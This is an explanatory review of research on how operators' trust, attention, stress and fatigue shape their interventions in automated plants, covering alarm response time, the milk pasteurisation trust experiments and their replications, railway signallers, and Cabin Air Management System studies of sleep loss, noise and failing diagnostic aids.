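# Human oversight of automated industrial plants: how operators' trust, attention and emotional state affect their interventions

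## What operators of automated plants do, and how trust and emotion enter

Operators oversee automated refineries, chemical works and power stations from control rooms, while the automation handles the minute-to-minute running. For much of a shift, an operator may change very little. Occasionally the automation cannot handle a situation, and the operator has to intervene by adjusting a setting, taking a pump into manual control or shutting the plant down. Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how operators' trust in the automation, their attention and their emotional state affect whether they intervene, how soon, and how well.

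### The control loop and what sits above it

Plant automation relies on control loops. In a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, liquid collects at the bottom and leaves through a valve. A sensor measures the liquid's level, and a controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the level the engineers want. The controller opens the valve wider when the reading is too high and closes it a little when the reading is too low. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats around the clock without human intervention.

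*Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes such a column in a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for polyester. Its normal level is 33% of the volume at the bottom. Level readings, together with temperatures, pressures and flows, make up the measured process state, and a loop can respond correctly only if its reading is accurate. In one simulated case, the feed to the column stopped and the level sensor failed. The valve opened fully, which was the wrong response, and the column drained.

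An alarm should sound at 20%, provided it has its own working sensor. An alarm requires a person to act, so the next layer of protection is the operator. The layer after that is a safety instrumented system, with separate sensors, logic and valves, which trips the plant (forces it into a safe state) once a reading crosses a set limit. Foord explains in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction* that designers typically assume an early alarm gives the operator a chance to save production, and that the trip will keep the plant safe if the operator fails.

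On that assumption, an operator's mistake costs only money, but some plants count an alarm and the operator's response to it as a safety function in its own right. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), permits this under certain conditions in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. Plants can claim only a small reduction in risk for it, because HSE's *Control systems* assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at the very best. In Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a former HSE inspector argues that major hazard safety must not depend on a person answering an alarm at all. But automatic trips can fail too, as one did at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. A tank gauge stuck, so no alarm sounded, and the independent switch that should have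 stopped the flow did not work either. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. Foord traces the switch's failure to a new design that slipped into its test position unless someone locked it correctly, which nobody on the site had understood.

The operator's job, usually called supervisory control, is to set goals for automatic controllers, watch them, and override them when necessary. How much is left to the operator depends on the level of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the machine does alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. The column's level loop does all four, while an alarm gathers information, does a little analysis,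 and leaves the rest to the operator.

### Why there are still operators

Automated plants still have human operators partly because of cost and politics. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that some modes of operation are not worth the expense of automating, and that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human in them. Her main point was that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they know how to automate, which leaves operators with the rare and difficult tasks. The automation also takes over the easy tasks, which operators used to learn from.

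Bainbridge described how automation weakens the skills operators need when they take over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner when taking over after a fault. That operator may not be able to tell whether the plant's odd behaviour comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current condition. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

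Watching the plant is also hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance to argue that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve a little more each hour, and the flow reading stays normal until the valve is fully open.

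Bainbridge's half-hour limit is probably too strong. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) cite an experiment in which people whose only task was monitoring caught almost every failure. Misses became common when the automation was highly reliable and other tasks competed for attention, even among experienced pilots and when faults were infrequent. Control-room operators nearly always have other tasks, so Bainbridge's worry still applies, though divided attention is a bigger cause than boredom. Her remedy also has some support. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, ten minutes of manual control made people substantially better at catching later failures.

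She thought a plant should shut down automatically where stopping it is simple and cheap, and that only a reliable automatic response will do where a failure unfolds within seconds. Operators are still needed in plants that are expensive or dangerous to stop. The better the automation works in these plants, the less practice their operators get, so the most successful systems may need the greatest spending on training, which she called perhaps the final irony. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to procedures and training. It argues that engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability, though few of their remedies would function without it.

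### What counts as a good intervention

To save the column, an operator has to notice the alarm, work out that the level reading is false, decide whether to close the valve by hand or stop the whole unit, and then do it. Akintoye and Harrow use the same four steps: detect, understand, decide, act. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) current method for estimating human error, which uses these steps and adds a fifth, coordination between teams. Separating the steps matters because failures at different steps can look identical from outside but need different remedies. For example, the level keeps falling whether the operator never saw the alarm or saw it and blamed the wrong valve.

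Time enters the method separately. NRC analysts calculate the probability that an operator fails as

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

where Pc is the chance of a mistake in one of those steps given adequate time, and Pt is the chance that the job takes longer than the plant allows. If Pc is 5% and Pt is 20%, the operator fails 24% of the time, and most of that has nothing to do with judgement.

The time available is called process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow estimate it by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the danger point by the speed at which the reading is moving. They put the danger point for the column at 5%, where vapour starts to break through. With the alarm set at 20% and the level falling by three percentage points a minute, the operator would have (20 − 5) ÷ 3, or five minutes. Citing a 2007 industry guideline, Akintoye and Harrow say an alarm should count as a safety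 layer only if the operator has at least 20 to 30 minutes. Foord notes that the 2013 edition sets no minimum, though the nuclear industry uses 30 minutes. In all three scenarios that Akintoye and Harrow simulated, the time was well below the 2007 minimum, so those alarms could not count as a safety layer, however calm or well trained the operator was.

Four outcomes are possible, according to whether the plant needed an intervention and whether the operator made one.

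| | Plant needs an intervention | Plant does not need one |
|---|---|---|
| Operator intervenes | Successful rescue, if the act is right and in time | Unneeded intervention: lost production, or a new disturbance |
| Operator holds back | Missed intervention | Correct restraint |

Intervention quality covers all four outcomes. An operator who trips the plant at every small fluctuation will never miss an emergency but will be useless. A correct intervention counts as a miss if it comes after the process safety time has run out. Experimenters can classify cases easily because they introduce the faults themselves. This is harder in a working plant, where an operator who shuts down early may never find out whether the trouble would have passed.

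### Trust and its neighbours

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a feeling informed by beliefs, that the automation will help the operator achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour, so trust can't be inferred just from whether the automation is switched on. An operator may trust a controller but run the pump by hand because there is no time to switch the controller on. Another may distrust the controller but leave it running because their workload is already too high.

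Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system in control for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Too little leads to disuse, and Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefit. Good calibration also has to be specific. An operator can reasonably trust the level controller but doubt the pressure controller beside it, or trust both in steady running but neither during start-up.

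Operators tend to take manual control when their trust in the automation is low and their self-confidence, the belief that they can run the process by hand, is high. Experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant tested this directly.

Operators are complacent when they check the automation less than its reliability warrants. They show automation bias when they follow automated advice, or take the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well, instead of looking at other evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It does not seem to come from a trusting character. In one experiment that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of automation failures and low scorers caught 18.7%, the opposite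 of what their scores would predict. The concept is also disputed, because checking takes effort and an operator who rarely looks at a controller that rarely fails may be dividing attention sensibly. A missed fault therefore does not prove complacency unless someone has worked out how often the operator should have looked.

Situation awareness is knowing what the plant is doing, what that means and what will happen next. The manual operators who arrived early were building something close to it before their shift. *Automation*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, states that people cannot maintain situation awareness passively, so it requires designers to give them an active role at any level of automation.

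Trust is partly a feeling. Lee and See argue that people come to trust a system by reasoning about evidence, by applying rules of thumb about that kind of system, and above all by responding emotionally when it meets or breaks their expectations. They quote an operator who used to judge a boiler by its sounds, its smells and the colour of its fire, and who said after computerisation: "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." The discomfort reflected a real loss of information. But much of Lee and See's case for emotion rests on relationships between people and on laboratory gambling tasks, so applying it to a control room is partly an assumption.

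### Emotion, mood, stress, fatigue and workload

Studies of operators often conflate emotion, mood, stress, fatigue and workload. Emotion is a fairly brief reaction to something in particular, such as fright at an alarm. Mood lasts longer and need not be about anything. Stress is the strain of facing demands that seem to exceed one's ability to cope. Affect covers emotion, mood and felt stress. Fatigue is a loss of capacity after long effort or too little sleep, and workload is how much of a person's capacity the task takes up. These states can easily occur separately. An operator can be exhausted at four in the morning with almost nothing to do, and a practised crew can enjoy a very busy start-up. Yet Bainbridge, summarising a preliminary survey of control tasks, reported "stress and workload" together, as low where processes were controllable and high where they moved fast, and the NRC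 method lists its weights for mental fatigue, time pressure and stress in a single table. When a study finds that "stress" impaired operators, it is worth checking which of these the researchers varied.

Trust and emotion are hard to measure. Researchers can ask operators to rate their trust, mood or workload, which asks about the feeling directly but interrupts the work and depends on honest answers. Eye trackers record where people look and how wide their pupils are, and other sensors record heart rate, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and the brain's electrical activity. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) treats the classification of an operator's state as a research field of its own. None of the sensor signals identifies a specific feeling. Skin conductance rises with fear, excitement and physical effort, and heart rate can rise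 for the same reasons. In one gambling experiment that Lee and See describe, healthy players' skin conductance jumped after a large loss, and later began to jump before risky choices that they had not yet consciously recognised as risky. The experimenters could interpret those jumps because they had arranged the losses. In a control room, the same jump might come from an alarm, an argument at shift handover or a walk up the stairs.

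## The milk pasteurisation experiments: trust and the switch to manual control

From the 1980s, the psychologist Neville Moray and two younger researchers, B. M. Muir and John Lee, studied trust in automation using a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. Students ran the plant, chose between automatic and manual control, and rated their trust while the experimenters made parts of the plant malfunction. Trust ratings are a crude measure, but they are more useful when the experimenter controls what the machine does. Much of the later research on why operators take over from automation builds on these experiments.

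### The plant and the task

Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it on to a heater. A valve then sorts the milk by temperature. Milk between 70°C and 85°C counts as pasteurised and goes to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the main vat for another pass, while hotter milk has burned and goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run dry, which shuts the plant down. These are the rules as Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, sets them out for a reprogrammed version of the plant. (Jieun Lee and John Lee are different researchers.)

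In manual mode, the operator types a target flow for the pump, while in automatic mode the pump adjusts itself to match the milk coming in. Jieun Lee's version automates only the pump, so the operator always sets the flow and temperature of the heating steam by hand. John Lee and Moray gave their participants two pumps and a heater, each with its own automatic and manual settings.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that the first of their experiments, published in 1992, consisted of 10 training trials followed by 50 experimental trials over three days. On trials 26 and 40, a pump stopped responding accurately and delivered a different flow from the one the operator requested. Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 10 throughout the experiment.

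Muir and Moray varied the faults more finely. In the experiment that others later repeated, six male engineering students trained for at least seven sessions, until they scored 80%, and then ran nine versions of the plant four times each. The versions combined three kinds of pump with three kinds of display. The pump delivered exactly the flow requested, or was off by a constant amount or by an amount that kept changing. Its display was either accurate or had one of the same two kinds of error. After a run, each student answered questions such as "To what extent do you trust the pump?" by marking 100-millimetre lines.

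### How trust moved from one trial to the next

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to their 1992 ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reprint it in a US Air Force report, because they wanted a cockpit aid to take on more or less work according to the pilot's predicted trust. With the constants multiplied out, it reads:

T(t) = 0.57 T(t−1) − 0.74 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

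T is trust, P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible, and F is the size of the fault. F is 0 when the pump works and rises from 1 for a 15% error to 4 for a 35% error. The label t means the current trial and t−1 the one before. A little over half of an operator's trust carries over from the last trial, good performance adds to it, and a fault reduces it. The plus sign in front of last trial's fault means that part of the lost trust returns as soon as the fault has gone.

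This example uses Lee and Moray's coefficients, but the plant's performance and the fault are invented. Suppose the plant has run at 80% with no faults for long enough that trust has settled, and the pump then develops a 30% error.

| | Before the fault | Fault trial | One trial later | Two later | Three later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault lasts one trial, performance stays at 80% | 9.1 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
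| Fault lasts one trial, performance dips to 60% for that trial | 9.1 | 5.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Fault continues, performance stays at 80% | 9.1 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

Operators' trust falls by more than two points after a fault, even when no milk is lost. Most of that trust returns once the pump works again, but the last few tenths of a point take several trials to recover. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reaches the same conclusion from a wider set of experiments, in which failures changed trust much more than successes did.

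In the equation, trust gradually falls towards 6.0 if the fault continues and nothing else changes. But according to Jieun Lee's summary, the students' trust was lowest when the fault first appeared and then partly recovered while the fault continued. Trust can recover this way in the equation only if performance improves, which would fit students who learned to work around a bad pump.

The equation describes those particular students and can give impossible values. A plant with no faults and perfect performance would eventually earn a trust rating of 11.4 out of 10. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding trials further back did not improve the fit, so these operators seem to have judged by the present and the immediate past. But each trial lasted only about six minutes, so this does not show that a refinery operator who has worked with the same controller for ten years would forget its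 history that quickly.

### Trust against self-confidence

An operator who has lost trust in the pump still needs a reason to believe that manual control will go better. John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments that asked students about both, and Lee and Moray published a paper under the same title in 1994. The difference between the two ratings turned out to matter for the choice of control. In words, their model is:

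use of automation now = a share of past use + a weight × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + chance

In the third experiment, the students' personal bias, a general leaning towards or away from automation, matched what they said about automation in general. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the three automatic controllers, which is a very good fit for a model of human choices. Some of that fit, though, comes from past use and personal bias. A student who ran the pump by hand in the last trial will probably do so in this one, whatever the ratings are.

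Invented weights make the logic easier to see. Suppose that both ratings run from 0 to 100, and that

use now = 0.5 × past use + (trust − self-confidence) + 10

Two operators, Anna and Ben, both trust the pump at 80. Anna's self-confidence is 60 and Ben's is 40. Anna's use of the automatic mode settles at 60% of the time, and Ben's at 100%. A fault then cuts both operators' trust to 50. Anna's use falls to 30% in the next trial, then to 15%, and keeps heading towards zero, so she ends up running the plant by hand. Ben's falls to 70%, then 55%, and levels out at 40%.

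Whether Anna is right to take over depends on how well she can run the pump, but the model uses only how well she thinks she can. In a second 1992 paper, *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray report that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances spoiled their manual control, even though automatic control was still available. The rest carried on by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure of the simulated plant. When the fault was in the automation instead, operators did switch to manual. Laziness does not explain the difference, because engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than typing a manual command.

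This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the model, because failing at manual control should lower self-confidence and push the operator back towards automation. Either the operators stayed self-confident despite failing, or past use influenced them more than their trust or self-confidence did. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, later gave more weight to past use. They model the operator as repeatedly choosing between automatic and manual control, with a preference that changes over time.

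Participants did not always stay in manual control. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) summarises pasteurisation work in which participants turned to the automation, even when it was unreliable, once they could not manage by hand. Still, the tendency to stay in manual control complicates the usual picture of the operator as someone who intervenes too late or not at all, because an operator can also take over at the right moment and then lose control of the plant by refusing to switch back to automatic control.

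### Which faults cost trust, and what operators watched

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence significantly reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

It can be reasonable to distrust a pump that behaves oddly but harmlessly, because it may cause harm later, and an operator who becomes suspicious only after production is lost has waited too long. But this distrust may also lead operators to abandon automation that still does the job better than they could. Trust grew over repeated runs when the pump was accurate and when it was wrong by a constant amount, but not when the error kept changing. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too much by asking for less.

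When one function of the pump went wrong, students also trusted its other function less. As good calibration requires, their distrust did not extend to a separate automatic component in the same plant or to other plants.

Muir and Moray also report a high positive correlation between trust and use. Students used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. However, they left the pump in automatic mode only about 12% of the time, so the correlation comes from people who mostly preferred to run it themselves.

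Students also monitored the automation less the more they trusted it. In John Lee's fourth experiment, operators likewise looked more often at automation they did not trust, and certain patterns of looking were associated with poor performance. When an operator's job is to catch rare failures, how closely they monitor may matter more than which control mode they choose, because they cannot respond to a fault they have not noticed. But the correlation does not show whether distrust makes people monitor more or monitoring gives them reasons for distrust, and both may be true. Less monitoring does not by itself amount to complacency.

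### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Muir had started from a theory of human relationships in which trust in a partner rests first on predictability (they act consistently), later on dependability (one can count on them in general), and finally on faith (they will come through in new situations). She expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. She and Moray asked students about all three and checked which answer best predicted overall trust at each stage. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, then predictability, which was the reverse of what she expected. Many researchers cited this finding, and it has intuitive appeal because people who know nothing about a machine have only faith to go on.

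Later experiments did not replicate Muir and Moray's result. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, in a study also published as a journal article in 2021. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage, from the first use of the automatic pump to the end. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, ran two more experiments, the second with engineering students like those in the original. In both, dependability came first, followed by predictability and faith. That order also contradicts Muir's prediction.

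These tests are not fully independent, because the two teams overlap and used a reprogrammed version of the same plant. Jieun Lee's thesis also credits Long and colleagues for part of the analysis of its second replication, which used six female and six male engineering students. In that replication, faith did rank first once, at the end of training.

Jieun Lee suggests that people have become used to automation since the 1980s, and also points to differences between Canada and Japan. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation. The original result came from six people, and the first replication analysed nine, after three had crashed the plant. Answers to the three questions tend to rise and fall together, so in such small groups chance can easily decide which one comes first. The dependability question, "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?", is also nearly the same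 as asking whether the student trusts the pump, so the answers should be expected to match. The replications are good grounds for dropping the claim that trust begins with faith, but they are weaker evidence of what it does begin with.

The claims that bear on intervention fared unevenly.

| Claim from the original experiments | First Tsukuba replication | Second Tsukuba replication |
|---|---|---|
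| Errors reduce trust | Yes for a variable display error; no overall effect of pump errors | Same |
| Operators use automation more when they trust it | Weakly (correlation 0.31) | No (0.09) |
| Distrust spreads within a component | Not found | Found |
| Distrust stops at the component | Not tested | Not tested |
| Operators monitor trusted automation less | Not tested | Not tested |

Even the 0.31 is less reliable than it looks, because the 324 ratings behind it come from only nine people, three of whom ran the pump entirely by hand and three entirely on automatic. Differences between a few individuals could produce most of it. The second replication also compared trust with self-confidence. Students left the pump on automatic 31% of the time when their trust was higher than their self-confidence, and 25% of the time when it was lower. Lee and Moray's model predicts a difference in this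 direction, but the gap is small. In the eight cases where the two ratings were equal, automatic use should have fallen between those figures, but it was only 18%.

The most worrying result in the replications is that students' trust in the pump did not reflect which errors harmed production. In both, a variable error in the display lowered trust but had no measurable effect on the production score, while a constant error in the pump itself lowered the score but had no significant effect on overall trust. In the first replication, trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a variably wrong one, while the score was 91% with a constant pump error and 95% with a variable one. The constant error was also the larger of the two, which makes the students' tolerance of it harder to justify.

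Part of the reason may be that the students could not tell pump faults from display faults. A pump that delivers the wrong flow and a display that shows the wrong flow can look identical from the control screen. Nine of the 12 students in the first replication said they had noticed errors, but they could not say how display errors differed from pump errors. This confusion also casts some doubt on the idea that distrust spreads within a component. In the second replication, students trusted the pump's control less when only its display was wrong, but they may not have known where the fault was. Jieun Lee notes that the reprogrammed plant ran at a lower flow than the original apparently did, which may have made the errors harder to spot.

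### From students to railway signallers

Students who run a simulated dairy for a few days risk only a low score. Balfe and colleagues observed 21 signallers at four British signalling centres to see whether the same patterns hold among professionals. All had at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting, which sets routes for trains according to the timetable and determines which late train goes first. The system does not indicate what it will do next. A signaller who expects a poor decision can block the automation on one stretch of track or set the route before it does, and rarely needs to switch the whole system off.

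A researcher sat beside each signaller for 90 minutes and recorded what he was doing every five seconds. Three signallers happened to be on duty twice, so there were 24 observations. On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring and 9% intervening, but the time each spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%. Each signaller also rated 19 statements about the system, the last of which was "I trust ARS". Balfe and colleagues then compared signallers who had worked at the same workstation at the same time of day, so that differences in traffic would not hide differences between people.

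Signallers who intervened less reported more trust. This supports the main claim of the pasteurisation experiments in a setting where mistakes delay real trains, and it is the best evidence that the claim applies outside the laboratory. The samples are small, with only eight low interveners and five high ones. The team also compared the two groups on 19 statements for each of three activities, which would produce about three significant differences by chance. They found nine, so chance probably does not explain all of them, though it could explain any particular one.

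Signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little gave similar trust ratings, so the link between trust and monitoring did not appear. This is only weak evidence against the earlier experiments, because the groups were small and the observer had to judge from posture how closely signallers were watching their screens. One result pointed towards a link, as signallers who spent more time chatting, reading or making tea were more likely to believe that the system was right when they were unsure about one of its decisions. None of them neglected the screens for long, and the longest absence from a workstation was just under three minutes.

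The two groups of signallers differed most clearly in how well they said they understood the system. Those who intervened less were more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, while ratings of its competence did not differ. Balfe and colleagues conclude that trust in real automation may be fundamentally different from trust in the laboratory, but the evidence does not require that conclusion. Muir and Moray changed the pump's competence from one plant to the next, so differences in competence were bound to affect the ratings. The signallers all worked with the same system and agreed that it did well on normal days and badly during disruption, so differences in their trust had to come from something else, such as how well each of them understood the system.

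A difference in how often people intervene is also weak evidence of who was right. Balfe and colleagues acknowledge that their method recorded what signallers did but not why. A signaller who intervened often may have been preventing delays that a more trusting colleague would have allowed, or may have been interfering with a system that was working well. The researchers observed one man at the same workstation on two days that both ran smoothly. He intervened far more on one day than on the other, and they could not explain why.

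## The cabin air experiments: sleep loss, stress and mood

Operators may intervene more on one day than on another because they slept badly, the control room is noisy, or they are in a bad mood. Observers in a working control room can't easily separate these causes from changes in the plant, but experimenters can by altering the operator's state while the plant stays the same. In the 1990s, the psychologist Bob Hockey and his colleagues at the University of Hull in England built a simulated plant for this purpose, called the Cabin Air Management System. Other teams later adapted it to study automated advice, and one version changes its level of automation according to the operator's heart and brain signals.

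### A simulated life-support plant

The plant keeps the air in a spacecraft cabin breathable. *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments* (Sauer, 1997), a doctoral thesis that Hockey supervised, describes how it works. In the full version of the plant, automatic controllers keep five variables within limits.

| Variable | Acceptable range | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 19.0–20.5% | Opens the supply below 19.5%, closes it at 20% |
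| Pressure | 970–1,040 millibars | Lets gas in below 990, vents it above 1,025 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.1–1.5% | Starts removing it above 1%, stops at 0.5% |
| Temperature | 18.5–23.0°C | Cools above 22°C, heats below 19.5°C |
| Humidity | 36–44% | Starts drying the air above 42%, stops at 38% |

The variables affect one another, which makes some faults awkward to manage. In an early version, air can leak out through the air conditioning, which makes the pressure fall sharply. The operator can stop the leak by switching the air conditioning off, but the air conditioning also removes carbon dioxide. The operator therefore has to turn it back on for a few seconds at a time to clear the carbon dioxide without losing much pressure. These connections can also help. If the cooler and its control panel both fail, the operator can still cool the cabin by letting in more liquid nitrogen.

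The operator's two main tasks are to keep the variables in range and to diagnose faults. The full version has 18 possible faults, including leaks, blocked valves, valves stuck open and controllers that do not respond to their limits. A repair takes a minute, during which the operator often has to run the affected part by hand. The secondary tasks are to acknowledge alarms (many of them false), record the oxygen tank level at fixed times and avoid wasting gas.

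The most useful feature for research on attention is that many readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them. Flow rates and tank levels disappear again ten seconds later. The computer records every click, so researchers know which readings an operator looked up before acting. Balfe and colleagues had to guess this from how the railway signallers were sitting. However, a click does not prove that the operator understood the reading.

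### A night without sleep

Sauer first tested 16 people, mostly postgraduate students in science and engineering, on a version with only three variables (oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide). After about six hours of training, each ran the plant in four two-hour sessions. Two sessions followed a normal night's sleep, and two followed a supervised night awake in the laboratory. Sauer also compared two screen designs. One gave access to all readings and controls at any time, while the other locked them until an alarm appeared.

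| Average over both screens | Normal sleep | No sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue (0–100) | 34 | 61 |
| Mental effort (0–100) | 41 | 51 |
| Anxiety (0–100) | 31 | 34 (not significant) |
| Time variables spent out of range | 12.5% | 13.2% (not significant) |
| Control actions per minute | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The sleepless participants felt much more tired and said they were trying harder, but they controlled the air almost as well as when rested. They checked the cabin readings less often and acted more often, and the extra actions were all simple on/off switching. They changed the controllers' settings, which requires predicting how the plant will respond, no more often than when rested. Sauer suggests that checking less was a riskier strategy, because the participants were relying on alarms instead of looking for trouble themselves.

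Sleep loss also removed the benefit of free access to the readings, which seems to help only operators who are alert enough to use it. With free access, rested participants correctly identified 72% of the faults, and sleep-deprived ones 59%. With the locked screen, the figures were 63% and 64%.

Response times can be a misleading measure of attention. Participants took twice as long to acknowledge alarms with the locked screen, and longest of all when they had not slept, but some admitted afterwards that they had ignored the alarms on purpose. The controls stayed unlocked while an alarm was showing, so a slow response gave them more control of the plant.

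The similar scores for controlling the air do not show that sleep loss is harmless. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect. They had also practised every fault before the experiment, and a sleep-deprived operator might still fail to recognise an unfamiliar leak.

### Hockey's account of strain

Hockey's explanation, the compensatory control model, is based on the idea that people regulate their own performance. A tired or stressed operator notices the work getting harder and can either put in more effort or demand less of himself. Most people protect the goal they think matters most and put less effort into the others. They do secondary tasks late or skip them, check fewer readings, and switch to methods that need less thought. The main output stays normal, but maintaining it takes more effort and later leaves the operator fatigued.

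If this is right, a plant's production figures are a poor guide to the condition of its operators. Two operators may keep the same column equally steady, one with plenty of attention to spare and the other with none. The difference matters when something unexpected happens, because the strained operator is already working as hard as he can and, having checked less, knows less about the plant's current condition.

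The sleep experiment gives this account mixed support. Effort rose and checking fell, as Hockey would expect, and the participants whose performance held up best reported the largest increases in effort. But few of the secondary tasks suffered. Participants who had not slept recorded the tank levels about as accurately as they did when rested, and Sauer concluded that they had tried to keep up all the tasks instead of sacrificing the less important ones. The model can explain this, because it allows people to compensate through effort alone, but a model that fits so many patterns is hard to prove wrong. The experiment also did not test the claim that matters most for safety, that strained operators will fail when something unexpected happens.

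### Noise, and eight months away

An experiment with noise gave clearer evidence that people neglect secondary tasks. Sauer had 25 people run the five-variable plant for three hours. In the second hour, they wore headphones that played the sound of drills and power saws at about 80 decibels.

| | First hour, quiet | Second hour, noise | Third hour, quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–100) | 41 | 46 | 36 |
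| Fatigue (0–100) | 46 | 61 | 64 |
| Mental effort (0–100) | 53 | 56 | 53 |
| Missed tank readings | 11.8% | 20.1% | 14.0% |

The noise did not significantly affect how well participants controlled the air or diagnosed faults, but they forgot many more tank readings. They forgot most when noise coincided with the hardest faults, as would be expected if they were saving their attention for the main task. A missed reading has no consequences in the simulation, but Sauer points out that some errors in real process plants happen because an operator forgets to do something at a set time, such as closing a valve.

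Anxiety and forgetting fell once the noise stopped, so the noise probably caused them. Fatigue kept rising in the last hour, which suggests that much of it came simply from working for three hours. Effort rose, but not significantly, so it is unclear whether participants protected the main task by trying harder, as they did in the sleep experiment.

Noise can also make people want to do less themselves. In a later experiment on a version of the plant with adjustable automation, 60 participants chose higher levels of automation when conditions were noisy. This is a sensible way to save effort if the automation works, but it leaves the operator less involved when it fails.

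Sauer also used the noise experiment to compare two kinds of training. One group learned fixed procedures for each fault, and the other learned how the parts of the plant affect each other. The procedure group diagnosed unpractised faults faster, in 115 seconds on average compared with 158, even though understanding the plant should help most with new faults. The two groups were about equally accurate. The test favoured procedures, because everyone had a guide that listed the symptoms of all the faults, practised or not. A fault missing from the guide would be a fairer test of understanding.

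Eight months later, 17 of the participants ran the plant again without having practised. They had lost little of their skill, and on some measures they did better than before. This is somewhat reassuring, given Bainbridge's warning that operators' manual skills fade without use. But these participants had never been experts, and skill at diagnosing faults on a screen may fade less than the smooth manual control she had in mind.

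All these participants came from a university, but Sauer also tested people living in harsher conditions, including three cosmonauts who spent 135 days in a simulated space station and a team that wintered in Antarctica for eight months. They showed some signs of strain but no serious breakdown in performance. With so few people, the study could have detected only large effects.

### Practising with an aid that fails

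At the Berlin Institute of Technology, Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues added an automated aid to the plant. When a fault occurs, the aid sounds an alarm, diagnoses the cause and recommends what to do. The operator can look up the same readings as before to check the diagnosis. Researchers know which readings are needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they can calculate what share of them an operator checked. This gives them a standard for judging complacency, which earlier experiments often lacked.

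The aid can fail by missing a fault or naming the wrong cause. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people who have seen an aid fail in training rely on it less afterwards. They analysed results from 23 engineering students, all of whom they had told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. About half of the students trained with an aid that missed two of the ten faults, and the others trained with one that never failed.

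In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice before the plant reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault three faults later, the two groups did almost equally well (22% and 18% failed to notice in time), because the first group had now experienced a real failure.

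Seeing missed alarms had made students look around the plant more while it was quiet, but it had not made them check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis on the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. An earlier Berlin experiment found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning, but they did not watch the plant more closely when there was no alarm.

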